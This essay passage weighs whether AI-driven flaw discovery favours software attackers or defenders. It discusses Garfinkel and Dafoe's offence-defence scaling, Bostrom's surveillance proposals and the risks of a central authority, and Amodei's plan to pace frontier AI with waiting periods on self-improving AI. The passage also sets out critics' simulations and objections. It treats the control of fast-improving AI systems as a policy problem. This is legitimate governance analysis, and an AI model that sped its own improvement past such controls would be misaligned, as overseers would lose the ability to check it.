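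When attackers and defenders each find few of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so equal growth in the share they find gives attackers more to use. Once each side finds more than half, further equal growth helps defenders because they miss fewer flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they found the same pattern in a model of invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps along its border where the attacker can mass troops, but a large enough army can hold the whole line.

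The later, defensive phase occurs only if defenders can cover every point of attack and a fully covered point is safe. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors would get in one another's way if defenders filled the sky with them. Equal growth on both sides would then keep favouring the attacker. Software defenders have a better chance because a program contains a finite number of flaws, although every update can add new ones.

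In this model, defenders also benefit when their tools resemble the attackers' tools. If both sides search with the same AI and find the same 50 flaws, no zero-days remain. But similarity among the defenders' own tools hurts them.

The assumption that defenders repair every flaw they find was far from true in 2026. If they repaired only half, equal growth in both sides' ability to find flaws would never come to favour defenders. If each side found 50 of 100 flaws, attackers would have 37.5 zero-days, and if each found all 100, attackers would have 50. Better search without faster repair may therefore prolong the phase that favours attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves call the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous.

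The table's last two rows describe a sudden jump better than the equal-growth case does. In those rows, the number of zero-days the attacker gets depends mainly on which side improves first. An attacker who finds 50 flaws while defenders find 10 gets 45 zero-days, nine times as many as when the numbers are reversed.

### The authority is also a target

Supporters of central control have to show that a central authority would do better than the defenders it replaces. Bostrom says complete protection would require states to have preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction. It would also require a global institution able to impose a solution on states with strong reasons to attack or to refuse cooperation. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that sends video and sound for AI systems to check. This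 would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom thinks that waiting for a danger to appear before building a surveillance system could be a mistake, because a published result might give anyone the means of mass destruction within days, while the system would take many years to build. One suggestion is to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, though Bostrom admits this could make oppression more likely. Bostrom takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

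Less drastic control had mixed results with the atomic bomb. The United States kept its project highly secret, but the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb four years after the first American one. Bostrom reports that without the spies it would have taken at most another year or two. Control was better at limiting the spread after that, and more than seventy years later only nine states had nuclear weapons, largely because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make. Training the most capable AI models also takes scarce equipment, but copying a published model takes almost none, so control has to come before publication. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* (2026) accuses Anthropic of understating how hard the technology will be to control.

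A jump could also defeat a central authority. In the threshold model, an authority with a strength of 9 would survive a jump of 6 but not one of 10, and attackers who defeated it might also gain whatever it had been guarding. Central control raises the level of attack needed to cause a disaster, but makes the disaster worse if an attack exceeds that level. It may also fail without a jump, as it did when hackers leaked the NSA method later used in WannaCry.

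A central authority can also become a danger. Bostrom calls a world government a possible single point of failure, because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Such a failure could last much longer than a mass hacking attack.

If each of the last three premises has an even chance of being true, central control prevents a disaster once in 800 years. If an authority's own failure would be equally bad, control is worth having only if the authority fails less often than that, and few institutions have lasted 800 years. If the disaster it prevents would be ten times worse than its own failure, it could fail once in 80 years and still be worthwhile. That ratio is easy to defend for a pathogen that could kill billions, but much harder to defend for an attack on hospital computers, particularly if the authority's rule would be hard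 to reverse.

These estimates depend heavily on who obtains the ability first. If the authority does, it can have the weaknesses repaired before anyone else learns of them, or keep them for its own use. If an attacker does, the authority becomes another target, more valuable than any hospital. If a company outside the authority's reach does, the authority may not know that the jump has happened. Several narrower controls avoid part of this problem. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. This would control one dangerous step without restricting the rest of biology.

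### Defenders first, and smaller steps

Several proposals try to get some of the benefit of central control without a permanent authority. One is to give defenders a new ability before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. This can keep attackers from getting the ability first, but only while the developer is ahead of its rivals. Competition protects against monopoly but shortens that head start. The developer also decides who counts as a defender, which gives a private company some of the power that critics of central control fear.

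Another way to reduce the risk is to limit the size of each jump. If the worked example's jump of 6 came as six steps of 1, and the narrow group restored its usual advantage after each one, a step would defeat only about 2.3% of its defenders, whereas the single jump would defeat nearly all of them. Smaller steps need not stop progress, but they help only if defenders have enough time between them to recover.

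Amodei's September essay argued for improving AI models more slowly, rather than stopping, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a leading model before using it in its own AI research. Amodei called this "a control rod", after the devices that slow a nuclear reactor, which fits Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improving AI to a chain reaction.

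Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

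Critics mostly think the waiting periods are too short. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested them in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a simulation of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed the arrival of superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The exact delays depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI can speed up research, but the reason they are small does not.

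The mathematician Olle Häggström wants a complete stop. In September, he compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He assumes six further generations of models, over which Anthropic's waits would add up to 84 days.

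Others object to who would do the pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race between a few companies is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning it and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that outside monitors of banks are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. Karpf was writing about the September essay. The November essay partly meets the objection by asking for legislation, but Anthropic's 14-day wait is still voluntary.

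The proposed wait also leaves a gap for distributed defenders, because restricting the use of a new model in research slows the developer but does not itself repair any hospital's software. The wait would do more if the developer gave defenders access to the model during that time and released it to the public only at the end. Even then, if fixes were available from the first day and organisations installed them at the pace Moody's found, 62% would still be unprotected after 60 days and 49% after 90. If repairs took 14 days on average, only about 1% would be unprotected after 60 days. At the slower pace, halving repair times would protect more defenders by day 60 than extending the wait would by day 90.
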